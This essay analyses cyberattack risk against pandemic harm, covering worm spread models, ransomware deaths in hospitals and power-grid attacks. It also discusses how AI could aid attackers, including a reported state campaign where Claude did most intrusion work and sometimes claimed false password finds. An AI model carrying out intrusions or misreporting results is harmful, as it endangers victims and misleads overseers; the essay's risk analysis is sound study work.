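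A Ukrainian criminal group released Conficker in 2008, and it infected about ten million computers. It attracted so much attention that the group never dared to use it for a major attack. Copies were still circulating a decade later on machines that nobody had cleaned or patched. A neglected computer can stay infectious for years, whereas people with COVID-19 usually recover or die within weeks.

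Major worms have become rare. Halstead and Righetti use a list of 17 from 1998 to 2023. Thirteen of them appeared before 2005, and only WannaCry and NotPetya appeared after 2008. Individuals probably wrote many of the early ones, sometimes in a few weeks. Email providers then learned to filter out infected messages. Microsoft began issuing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, and in 2004 it changed the default update setting on Windows XP, which raised the share of users with up-to-date systems from 5% to 90%.

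This history partly supports Kurzweil's claim that defences against computer viruses work. But he wrote in 2000, and the defences improved this much only after several more years of serious outbreaks.

### The epidemic model with machines in place of people

The reproduction number of a worm that searches at random is easy to write down:

R = attempts per hour × share of attempts that find a vulnerable machine × hours until someone cleans or disconnects the infected machine

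Suppose, with invented numbers, that an infected computer tries 10,000 addresses an hour and that one in 5,000 belongs to a vulnerable machine. It would infect two others an hour. If it runs for ten hours before someone unplugs it, R is 20.

WannaCry's doubling time gives a rough estimate of how quickly owners would have had to disconnect infected machines to bring R below 1. Suppose each infected computer infects b others per hour and nobody has started to clean up. After t hours, infections have grown by a factor of exp(b t), which reaches 2 when b t is about 0.69. If doubling takes 1.2 hours, b is about 0.58, so each machine infects another about every 1.7 hours, and owners would have had to disconnect infected machines within that time on average. For Slammer, even at its average pace, they would have had less than a minute.

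If infected machines instead stay online for a day, R for WannaCry is about 14. Patching alone would then stop the worm only if it covered 93% of the machines that are still vulnerable, whereas immunising 60% of people would stop a disease with an R of 2.5. This helps explain how WannaCry could spread two months after the patch came out, even though many owners had installed it.

At an R of 14, the final-size equation used for COVID-19 predicts that the worm will infect nearly every vulnerable machine. Slammer came close to this. But the equation assumes that infected individuals recover on their own, while computers recover only when someone intervenes, and owners can disconnect all their machines at once.

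The model also needs changes that mostly favour the defenders. A worm can infect only machines with the flaw it exploits. The 400 million computers exposed to EternalBlue were about a fifth of the world's total, and Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 user infected by WannaCry.

One patch works on every vulnerable machine, so the main delay is getting owners to install it. In data from 2008 to 2014, a typical patch took around 100 days to reach half of users, although this varied greatly between programs. Halstead and Righetti think 90% of users of common software now install patches within two weeks to three months. When attackers were exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, owners patched 80% of the servers within ten days. Even ten days is far too long against a worm that doubles in an hour, so a patch mainly helps if it exists well before the attack.

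People can also wipe an infected computer and reinstall everything, or replace it for a few hundred dollars, whereas doctors have no equivalent treatment for a patient whose lungs have failed. A company with a safe backup can restore lost data, but a worm with full control of a machine may destroy the backups too, as nearly happened to Maersk.

Finally, an ordinary worm makes exact copies of itself, so one web address could stop WannaCry everywhere, and security software that recognises one copy can recognise them all. COVID-19, by contrast, kept producing new variants. Some worms are exceptions. Conficker's code changed after its release, and Scientific American reported that a worm researchers built in an isolated laboratory in 2026 used AI to learn as it spread.

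In its first few hours, a worm can spread much faster than any disease, before people have time to respond. After that, the number of machines it can infect falls quickly as owners disconnect, patch and rebuild them. COVID-19 spread far more slowly, but people had no comparable way to end it.

### The cost, and how much worse it could have been

Estimates of damage from worms are poor. At a 2003 congressional hearing, estimates for a single worm, SoBig, ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Halstead and Righetti therefore focus on the two 2017 attacks and put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya.

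The NotPetya figure relies mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues. They added up $1.8 billion in losses that eight large companies reported, then compared those companies' customers with similar firms that had no link to the attack. The customers had lost another $7.3 billion, for a total of $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars. That total includes business that rival firms probably picked up, which was not a loss to the world as a whole, but it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine, where three-quarters of the infections were. A cruder estimate, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5% of national output, is only $2.6 billion worldwide.

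The WannaCry figure is even less reliable. It was scaled up from an estimate of £6 million in losses to English hospitals, but the British government put the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million. If each infected machine had cost as much as one hit by NotPetya, the total would have been about $4 billion. That is probably too high, because WannaCry did less damage to each computer.

Both attacks could have been much worse. WannaCry might have had no kill switch, NotPetya might have attacked every country, and either might have used a flaw that had no patch. Several rough methods can be used to estimate the harm such an attack would have done in 2017.

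| Method | Damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Let WannaCry double every 1.2 hours for 13 more hours, with no machine patched | $3.9 trillion | Assumes that growth never slows and that every extra infection costs as much as the early ones |
| Apply Ukraine's claimed 0.5% loss to the world economy | $408 billion | Relies on a figure that nobody can verify |
| Replace 5% of the world's two billion computers at $500 each | $50 billion | Leaves out lost business |
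| Use the insurance market Lloyd's three worm scenarios | $85–193 billion | Gives few details of some calculations, and the worm spreads by email |

Halstead and Righetti put the replacement cost at $25 billion, but multiplying their inputs gives $50 billion. The difference does not affect their conclusion that the worst versions of the two attacks would have cost on the order of $100 billion.

Their reasons for rejecting a figure in the trillions seem sound. A worm's growth slows once it has infected a third to a half of the vulnerable machines, and by then many owners have disconnected theirs. Costs also don't rise in proportion to infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the others adds less. In the Lloyd's scenarios, between about 30 million and 73 million computers are infected, at around $2,700 each, far below NotPetya's estimated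 cost per machine. But the scenarios may understate how far a worm could go, since they assume that it would infect only 10–20% of the computers in most companies it entered, and NotPetya infected a far larger share in several.

A $100 billion attack would cost roughly a hundredth as much as COVID-19 cost the economy. It is uncertain whether a similar worm could do as much damage now. Modern security software looks for suspicious behaviour, such as one computer suddenly contacting thousands of others, and attackers often need to combine three or four exploits to do what EternalBlue did alone. Halstead and Righetti use $150 billion as a rough upper limit for an attack today.

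### How much AI could add

Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published their report in July 2026, mainly to estimate how much AI could increase this risk. They argue that the hardest part of making a destructive worm is what they call an *elite exploit*. It requires no action by the victim, lets the attacker run any code with at least an administrator's powers, and works against at least ten million systems.

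Their evidence is mostly circumstantial. The NSA's analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, while ready-made ransomware sells for about $1,000. States pay millions of dollars for elite exploits, which would be strange if lone hackers could produce them. The two major worms since 2009 also appeared within weeks of a leak that made such exploits free. But the leak also suggests that obstacles remain even when an exploit is freely available. Although thousands of hackers could download EternalBlue, only states used it for attacks on this scale before most owners had installed the patch, and North Korea's attempt was full of errors.

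The risk model considers five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members can make the worm by the chance that at least one of them would want to release it within a year. Call the result for class i pᵢ. The chance of at least one attack is then

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

and the expected damage is P multiplied by the cost of an attack. The model covers only the first major worm in a year, because that attack might inspire imitators or frighten people into improving their defences.

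The table shows Halstead and Righetti's own median estimates, assuming no further progress in AI. Multiplying across each row gives the last column.

| Class of attacker | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Yearly chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | about 0% | 1% | 99% | about 0% |
| Individual professional | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Team of ten | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
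| State team of 100 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| State team of 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Together these come to about a 4% chance of an attack each year. Two such attacks occurred between 2009 and 2025, which works out to about 13% a year. Two events are too few to establish a rate, but some of the difference may arise because the model leaves out leaked exploits. Both worms used an exploit that someone else had developed.

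According to these numbers, few people who are able to release a destructive worm want to, and the people who do want to lack the ability. AI would be dangerous mainly because it could give them that ability. The report expresses this as a hypothetical test result called *Elite Exploit Uplift*, in which a study at the end of 2025 finds that frontier AI lets 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. It also supposes that anyone can download the AI model and that the model has no safeguards.

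If the 25% is entered in the table as the chance that individual professionals can develop an exploit, their yearly chance of an attack rises from almost nothing to 1.7%. The increase is limited because most of them still could not finish the worm. If AI also did the rest of the work, the figure would be 21%. Halstead and Righetti think that a model able to write elite exploits would probably be good at the other programming too, so the higher figure may be closer to the truth.

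Even that calculation may understate the danger, because it treats a whole class of attackers as either able or unable. The survey estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers. A quarter of them would be 2,500 to 25,000 people, and the attack needs only one who is both capable and willing. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that it might have been better to include the number of attackers separately.

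Using the survey's estimates and their own, they find that Elite Exploit Uplift would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The uncertainty is large, with the top of each group's 90% range between ten and a hundred times the bottom.

### What the survey found

The survey covered cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. In the first round, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts replied. In the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and only four experts replied. All of them received a 16-page version of the report that left out the report's own estimates.

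Besides estimating parts of the model, respondents in the first round judged the total risk directly. These are the medians for 2026.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, without uplift | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, with uplift | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms, without uplift | $15 billion | $10 billion |
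| The same, with uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion worm roughly triples in both groups, and expected damage rises two- to fivefold. But the starting level of damage is about ten times what would be expected from past damage, and Halstead and Righetti find that level implausible.

Part of the explanation may be how respondents treated extreme outcomes. Damage from worms probably has a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. The median respondent in each group put the chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026 at about one in a thousand, even without uplift. That possibility alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected damage. Yet such an attack would cost at least five times as much as the worst Lloyd's scenario. Ruling it out would lower the totals considerably, and considering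 it slightly more likely would raise them by billions of dollars.

The tripling does not depend on these totals, so it is probably the more useful result. But it is still the judgement of about twenty people on a hypothetical question. The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. They had no chance to discuss their answers with one another.

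The estimates differed most on motives. In the second round, the median superforecaster gave a 90% chance that at least one skilled team of ten would be willing to release a destructive worm within a year. The median expert put it at 60%, and Halstead and Righetti at 4%. They point out that criminal gangs avoid attacks that would bring the world's police after them, but say they have little confidence in their figure.

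Respondents generally thought that safeguards on AI models, or giving software companies access before the public, would reduce the risk, but they again disagreed about how much. Several doubted that a four-month head start was enough time to find and fix the flaws.

The report's largest limitation is that its survey ended before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031 or 2032 and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report gives two dates for each). Halstead and Righetti now consider these forecasts conservative. When they finished writing, they did not think AI had reached the threshold, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public, but they could not rule out that such a version would reach it.

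The estimates also cover only economic damage from worms that destroy data and cannot rewrite themselves. They leave out deaths, attacks on physical equipment and effects on relations between countries. A high estimate is therefore a reason to take worms seriously, but not evidence that they could kill as many people as a pandemic.

### What the copies do

In 2000 a worm called ILOVEYOU reached about 50 million computers in ten days, but there is no sign that it killed anyone. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, although the infection could not spread from person to person.

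Every new infection with a dangerous biological virus puts another person's life at risk, because the virus reproduces inside the body it harms. A computer worm can spread without damaging the machines it infects, as Slammer and Conficker did. NotPetya did destroy data, but most of the machines it reached were office computers, and losing them cost money, which is broadly consistent with Joy's argument.

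An attacker might try to overcome this by writing a worm that damages physical equipment, as the United States and Israel did with Stuxnet, which they used against Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet sabotaged equipment only when it found the particular Siemens control systems used at one Iranian plant. The full operation reportedly cost $1 billion to $2 billion, including mock centrifuges for testing the worm. Copying a program costs almost nothing, but working out how to break a particular kind of machine can be expensive, and the next factory may use a different kind.

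The worms of 2017 are only partly reassuring. North Korea apparently wanted money and Russia wanted to hurt Ukraine, so neither attack shows what someone trying to kill as many people as possible could do. Patients' lives can also depend on ordinary office computers. NotPetya encrypted virtually every Windows computer in a group of Ukrainian hospitals and infected every one in an American hospital network. Whether patients died would have depended on how well doctors and nurses could work without those computers.

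## Ransomware in hospitals: deaths that need a new attack each time

Doctors and nurses can treat patients without computers, but they work more slowly and with less information, so some patients die who would otherwise have lived. Ransomware attacks on hospitals provide the best evidence of how deadly cyberattacks can be, because researchers have counted the extra deaths.

### How an attack on computers harms patients

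*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries. People with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries are in danger because they cannot wait for treatment, and a hospital that loses its computers often sends ambulances elsewhere and takes longer to complete blood tests and scans. People with cancer or diabetes are also in danger, since their ongoing treatment depends on digital systems. In some attacks, radiotherapy machines stopped working and clinicians had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. Without a patient's records, staff may not know that the patient has an allergy or takes a blood-thinning drug.

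The review lists kinds of harm but does not estimate how common they are. Of its 316 examples, 184 come from Reddit posts, including staff reports of deaths, which are hard to verify.

Ransomware attacks also disrupt nearby hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* covers two hospitals close to a health system that was under attack for a month. They had more ambulance arrivals, longer waits and more confirmed strokes. Straw and colleagues cite a study of patients who went to hospitals near an attacked one after their hearts stopped outside hospital. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. One such survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%, so the figure may be based on very few people. The extra patients stop coming once the attacked hospital reopens, and the disruption does not spread to a third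 hospital as an infection would.

### The Medicare study

The strongest evidence on deaths comes from the records of Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked these records to a database of ransomware attacks between 2016 and 2021.

Sicker patients stay in hospital longer, so the patients present on any given day are more likely to die than the average patient. The researchers therefore needed two comparisons. At the attacked hospitals, they compared patients who were there when the attack began with patients who had arrived in the previous five weeks and already left. They then made the same comparison, for the same dates, at hospitals that were not under attack. The effect of the attack is

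(A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

where A₁ is the death rate among patients present at the attacked hospitals, A₀ is the rate among those who had already left, and C₁ and C₀ are the same rates at the comparison hospitals. In the raw data, the first gap was 3.95 percentage points and the second was 2.77, which leaves 1.18 points for the attack.

After adjusting for patients' age, illnesses and treatment, Neprash and colleagues estimated that the attacks raised the death rate by 1.27 percentage points, or 1.40 points when the comparison was with hospitals attacked later. The usual death rate was about 3.7%, so the risk of dying rose by 34–38%, or roughly one extra death for every 75 patients in the hospital at the time. According to Straw and colleagues, the study attributes 69 to 76 Medicare patient deaths to the attacks, about one a month.

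The design is convincing because these patients were already in hospital, so ambulances taking healthier patients elsewhere cannot explain the result. The size of the effect is less certain. In an earlier version of the paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found an increase of only 0.77 points, of borderline statistical significance, with the first comparison group and 1.2 points with the second. They also found no increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, so some of the people who died in hospital might have died soon afterwards anyway.

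The earlier version also shows that the effect on deaths varied by attack and by patient group. In the 31 attacks that news reports linked to diverted ambulances or delayed care, the death rate rose by 36–55%. Among Black patients across all the attacks, it rose by 62–73%.

Neither version found a significant increase in deaths among inpatients at neighbouring hospitals. This is compatible with the cardiac arrest result, because inpatients are less exposed to a crowded emergency room than people arriving by ambulance.

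### Deaths that are hard to attribute

Proving that an attack killed a particular person is much harder. In 2020 a German woman died after a ransomware attack forced her ambulance to go to a more distant hospital, but prosecutors could not show that the delay had killed her. A US lawsuit over the later death of a baby born during an attack ended in a settlement.

The clearest official finding concerns Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals in London. On 3 June 2024 the criminal group Qilin attacked it with ransomware. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. Manx Radio reported that it delayed 1,100 cancer treatments and more than 1,000 operations. One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly, and the hospital's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for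 a blood test. Claims Journal (2025) called this the first known case of health officials publicly confirming that a cyberattack caused or contributed to a death.

Officials have probably missed many other deaths from ransomware attacks. When a very ill patient dies during an attack, the death may look like any other, and researchers can see the increase in deaths only by comparing many hospitals.

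Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found no rise in deaths in English emergency departments during the week of the attack. They call deaths a crude measure of harm, and their count leaves out anyone who died on a ward. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* reports higher mortality in 2017 at hospitals that WannaCry affected. But a disruption lasting about a week is unlikely to have noticeably raised the death rate for the whole year, so the worm may have hit hospitals that already had worse outcomes.

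Security measures might also lead to deaths. Krebs on Security (2019) described research at Vanderbilt University that found more deaths among heart patients in the months and years after a hospital data breach. The researchers blamed hospitals' new security measures, which can slow down staff. This evidence is weaker than the Medicare study's, partly because the breaches included incidents as minor as a misplaced laptop.

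### One supplier, many hospitals

The Synnovis attack shows that one intrusion can affect many hospitals without self-replicating code. NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack* lists as affected four hospital and mental health trusts, two community services, and family doctors in six London boroughs. They all relied on the same laboratories.

An attack on the American company Change Healthcare in February 2024 had a far wider reach. The company passes insurance claims and payments between insurers, pharmacies, doctors and hospitals. The attackers used a stolen password to enter a remote-access service that did not require a second proof of identity. When the company shut down its systems, pharmacies across the country struggled to process prescriptions and hospitals could not collect payments. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 74% of hospitals reported direct effects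 on patient care. The company's owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom.

The hospitals' own computers still worked, so the average hospital probably suffered much less than one under direct attack. But the attackers affected thousands of organisations by breaking into one. To do it again, they would have to break into one of the few other suppliers of similar importance.

### How many attacks would it take to kill 100,000 people?

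For ordinary ransomware, the yearly death toll is roughly

H = N × h

where N is the number of hospitals attacked in a year and h is the average number of deaths per attacked hospital. Doubling N takes about twice as much work by attackers, whereas an epidemic grows without any.

The Medicare study covers 148 attacked hospitals, so 69 to 76 deaths is about 0.5 per hospital. At that rate, killing 100,000 people a year would require 200,000 hospital attacks. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, so criminals would have to attack each one every eleven days. Hospitals take two to three weeks to recover from an attack.

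The true value of h is certainly higher than 0.5, because that figure leaves out patients with other insurance and is based on people who were already in hospital when the attack began. The table therefore also includes a value five times as high, and the value at which attacking every American hospital once would be enough.

| Deaths per attacked hospital | Hospitals attacked per year to reach 100,000 deaths | Multiple of the 2016–2021 US rate |
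|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Medicare patients only) | 200,000 | 8,000 |
| 2.5 (five times as many) | 40,000 | 1,600 |
| 17 | about 6,000 | 240 |

Attacks have become more common, but not nearly fast enough to close this gap. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals*, which also covers clinics and other health providers, counts 43 attacks in 2016 and 91 in 2021. If the number kept doubling every five years, a 1,600-fold increase would take more than fifty years.

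The formula assumes that h stays the same as N grows, which would not be true of a very large attack. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients whom attacked hospitals lost. If those hospitals were down too, the patients would have nowhere to go. Ghafur and colleagues similarly noted that nobody knew how English hospitals would have coped if WannaCry had infected many more of them. Seventeen deaths per hospital may therefore be possible if attackers disabled a whole country's hospitals at once and kept them down. They would probably need a worm or a compromised shared supplier to do that, since criminals who break into hospitals one at a time leave the others running.

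Two incidents in late 2026 show how much the harm depends on recovery time. *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026) reported that the hospital diverted ambulances for about two hours on 26 October and began restoring its systems the same afternoon. *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (EMS1, 2026) reported that Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire had been diverting ambulances for more than three weeks, since 9 November, and that a neighbouring hospital was asking crews to take non-critical patients elsewhere. Long diversions are especially dangerous in rural areas. Straw and colleagues cite a finding that the nearest unaffected hospital is four to seven times as far away for rural hospitals as for urban ones.

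### AI as a substitute for replication

The main objection to this reasoning is that N depends on the supply of skilled labour, and AI could make that labour very cheap. Attackers might then cause as much harm with many separate attacks as with one that spreads by itself.

There is good evidence that AI can do much of the work of a cyberattack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to spy on about thirty organisations. Claude carried out 80–90% of the campaign, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. It also searched stolen data and sorted it by its value to intelligence services, according to a passage from Anthropic's report quoted in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did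 not work. The group wanted secrets and had no reason to shut anything down, but ransomware gangs have to break into networks in much the same way.

The evidence on AI-written ransomware is weaker. PromptLock, which the security company ESET reported in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware, turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. It could write its own malicious code and messages to victims. Ready-made ransomware is already cheap, so having AI write more of it would not help criminals much. AI that could break into hospitals and negotiate with them would save far more labour. Also in August 2025, Anthropic reported that criminals had used Claude for large-scale data theft and extortion.

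If AI does a share a of the work on each attack at almost no cost, the same people can carry out 1/(1 − a) times as many attacks. That is five to ten times as many if AI does 80–90% of the work, as in the espionage campaign. For a 1,600-fold increase, AI would have to do more than 99.9% of the work. The remaining human tasks therefore limit the number of attacks, even if they take up very little of the original effort.

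The calculation leaves out newcomers who could not attack without AI, and they could raise the number further. It also leaves out the obstacles gangs face. They must launder their ransoms and avoid the police, and a hospital attacked every few weeks soon has no money left to pay them. Someone who only wanted to kill would not care about payment, but few past attackers on hospitals seem to have had that aim.

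If AI carried out every step of an attack, the number of attacks would depend on the cost of computing and the number of vulnerable targets. The death toll could be very large, but each attack would still cost the attacker money. The harm would become self-replicating only if the AI acted as a worm, using the computers it broke into to run more copies of itself.

### Small attacks, large yearly losses

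In 2025 some specialists doubted that AI would make cyberattacks much worse in the near future. Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* quotes two of them, including John Halstead, co-author of the GovAI report on worms, who argued that past damage was small on a world scale. NotPetya, possibly the most expensive cyberattack in history, cost about $10 billion. He also thought that breaking into the most important infrastructure required long, independent work in unfamiliar systems, and that an AI able to do this would be close to human-level general intelligence.

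Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, said early attempts to have AI break into a network had produced results that "aren't great". He expected AI to improve at this, but thought it would favour defenders in the long run because they can fix the flaws they find. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, objected in the same article that people had too little experience with such systems to know how safe anyone was.

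The espionage campaign has made Schneier's remark about what AI could do in 2025 out of date, but it doesn't refute his long-run argument, which depends on how quickly organisations fix their security flaws. Hospitals are poorly placed to do this because many run old software and have little money for security. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that AI could improve security overall and still do harm if it mainly protected rich organisations while criminals used it against poorer ones.

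Halstead's point about past damage holds for single attacks, but his later work with Lukosiute and Righetti shows that small attacks together do far more damage. They estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, fifty times the cost of NotPetya. Individuals lose about $200 billion, mostly to fraud. Businesses and other organisations lose another $200 billion to theft and repairs, and spend $100 billion on prevention.

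The 90% range is wide, from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate for businesses starts from a British survey in which 43% had suffered a breach or attack within a year. Of those, 16% had suffered a bad outcome, and the worst incident had cost them £8,260 on average. That comes to about $726 per business. The researchers then triple this figure to allow for other incidents, which they admit is a guess, and scale it up to the British and then the world economy.

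The estimate for individuals may be too low. It relies on a 2020 survey of six crimes that made up 30% of reported cybercrime against individuals. By 2024 the same crimes made up 14%, but the calculation still uses 30%. With 14%, losses to individuals would be about $440 billion.

Even so, the total would be far below the figures that often appear in the news. *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) cites a prediction by the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures that cybercrime would cost $10.5 trillion in 2025, about a tenth of the world's annual output. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that security companies gain publicity from large numbers. Other totals are estimates of what could be lost. One model from the research organisation RAND reaches $22.5 trillion by taking the share of revenue that companies lost in about 900 unusually serious incidents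 and applying it to whole industries.

At $500 billion a year, cybercrime would take nearly thirty years to cost the $13.8 trillion that the International Monetary Fund projected for COVID-19. This comparison overstates the harm from cybercrime in one way, because thieves can still spend stolen money, whereas output lost in a pandemic is gone. But it understates the harm in another, because the $500 billion leaves out deaths and most of the business lost while systems are down.

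Adding up small attacks therefore makes a much stronger case about money than about lives. If AI raised cybercrime losses by 20%, the extra cost would be $100 billion a year, about the same as the one-time cost of the 2017 worms in their worst possible versions. Some AI companies have treated losses of that size as catastrophic, although their safety policies mostly concern single events. A 20% increase might also go unnoticed, because the uncertainty in total losses is much larger.

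## Attacks on the power grid: could infrastructure damage match a pandemic

Ransomware attacks on hospitals kill relatively few people, partly because neighbouring hospitals, the water supply and the telephones keep working. A long power cut could stop all of these at once. If a cyberattack could ever kill as many people as a pandemic, it would probably do so by causing a long power cut. The blackouts that hackers are known to have caused so far have been small and lasted a few hours at most.

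### What hackers have done to power grids

In December 2015, Russian hackers took control of computers at three regional power companies in Ukraine and switched off about thirty substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* reports 250,000 people. The hackers also disabled computers that staff used to run the network, so engineers drove to the substations and turned the power back on by hand. A year later, another Russian attack cut power to about a fifth of Kyiv for roughly an hour, and engineers again restored it by hand.

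In late December 2025, hackers attacked energy facilities in Poland, including wind and solar farms. *BREAKING NEWS*, an online commentary, summarises a warning about the attack that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued in February 2026. The attackers got in through poorly secured devices reachable over the internet. They damaged the small computers that pass commands to equipment and wiped data from operators' control systems, but nobody lost power. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the national transmission network was never in danger. The security company Dragos said an attack in midwinter could be lethal because people depend on electricity for heating.

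Suspected Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days in July 2026 (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*). A minister described the plant as a small-scale generator, and its loss had no noticeable effect on the national supply. Around the same time, a coordinated attack hit more than thirty community water utilities in the United States. The American grid had avoided any large-scale breach as of March 2026, but a senior energy official warned that its rapid expansion to supply AI data centres was giving attackers more targets (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*).

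The most disputed case is the blackout in Caracas on 3 January 2026, when American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Unnamed US officials told The New York Times that American hackers had turned off the city's power and were able to restore it within minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. Some neighbourhoods near the military base where Maduro was staying had no power for up to 36 hours. In Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026), a former US Air Force cyber officer pointed out that several substations were working again within two hours, which would be surprisingly fast if bombs had hit them.

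But CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes bullet holes, fires and wrecked equipment at three substations, and experts who saw the footage thought this damage alone could explain the outages. One of them, Earl Shockley, suggested that American forces could have used hacking to blind the defenders and physical damage to stop engineers from restoring power quickly. If so, even one of the world's most capable cyber forces relied on physical damage to prolong a blackout on an old and poorly defended grid.

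Russia has some of the world's most experienced grid hackers, but it has done most of its damage to Ukraine's power supply with explosives. By September 2023, more than 6,500 missiles and 3,500 drones had destroyed about half of the country's energy infrastructure, according to figures in Power Magazine. In December 2026, while Russian strikes were causing long outages in Kyiv, pro-Russian hackers put a propaganda image on the website of the city's electricity distributor (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*). Russia would presumably use fewer missiles if hacking could do the same damage for less money.

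### Why blackouts spread quickly and end quickly

A power grid has to produce electricity at the moment people use it. If a power line fails, the current moves to other lines, which may then overload and disconnect. Failures can therefore spread across a whole country without further action by whoever caused the first one. The blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, began when power lines in Ohio touched trees. In Spain and Portugal in April 2025, a rise in voltage caused generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage further. The system then collapsed within seconds, according to the International Energy Agency.

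If each failure in this kind of cascade causes more than one other on average, the number of failures grows by itself, as infections do when R is above 1. But the cascade ends at the edge of the connected grid, usually within minutes, and most of the equipment still works. Engineers can then restart the power stations one by one. To prolong the blackout, the attacker has to keep stopping them at every site that matters. Prolonging a large blackout is therefore bounded harm, even if starting it was self-replicating.

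Power companies install relays, which disconnect lines and transformers before they burn out. This makes short blackouts more likely but helps prevent long ones. In March 1989, a solar storm caused seven relays in Quebec to trip almost simultaneously, and the grid collapsed within 93 seconds. Six million people lost power, but only for nine hours. *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019) suggests that the speed of the collapse probably saved the transformers from overheating.

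The variety of equipment is another obstacle. About 1,900 organisations run parts of the main American electricity system, using machines of many makes and ages. A hacker who has learned to control one company's substations may have to start almost from scratch at the next. WannaCry, by contrast, needed only one flaw shared by hundreds of thousands of computers. The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that disrupting the American grid would be extremely difficult but not impossible, and would take months of planning and a team with a wide range of skills.

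Variety and manual control may not last. Utilities that buy the same internet-connected controllers give attackers a common target, as the small sites in Poland may have done. A company that has automated its substations may no longer employ enough people to run them by hand. The US government is also worried about the equipment itself. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), which President Trump signed in August, accuses foreign actors of "creating and exploiting vulnerabilities" in the grid. A hidden flaw in a widely used foreign-made device could affect many companies at once, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did.

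### What a $100 billion attack would take

The most careful public estimate of the worst case comes from Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (GovAI, July 2026), which defines a catastrophe as $100 billion in economic damage. No standard threshold exists. Halstead and Righetti note that California's law on advanced AI uses $1 billion, while OpenAI tracks AI capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage.

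Van der Merwe calculates that a blackout would have to affect about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage, which works out to about $140 per person per day. That rate is plausible because official estimates of what the 2003 blackout cost the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion, or very roughly $80 to $200 for each person who lost power for a day.

No hacker has come close to this. The disruption from a blackout can be measured by multiplying the number of people by the hours they spend without power:

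- Ukraine, 2015: 250,000 people × 6 hours = 1.5 million person-hours
- The $100 billion attack: 100 million people × 168 hours = 16.8 billion person-hours

The second figure is about 11,000 times the first, which matches GovAI's statement that the attack would be four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any on record. The Ukraine figure is a high estimate because it assumes that everyone was without power for the full six hours.

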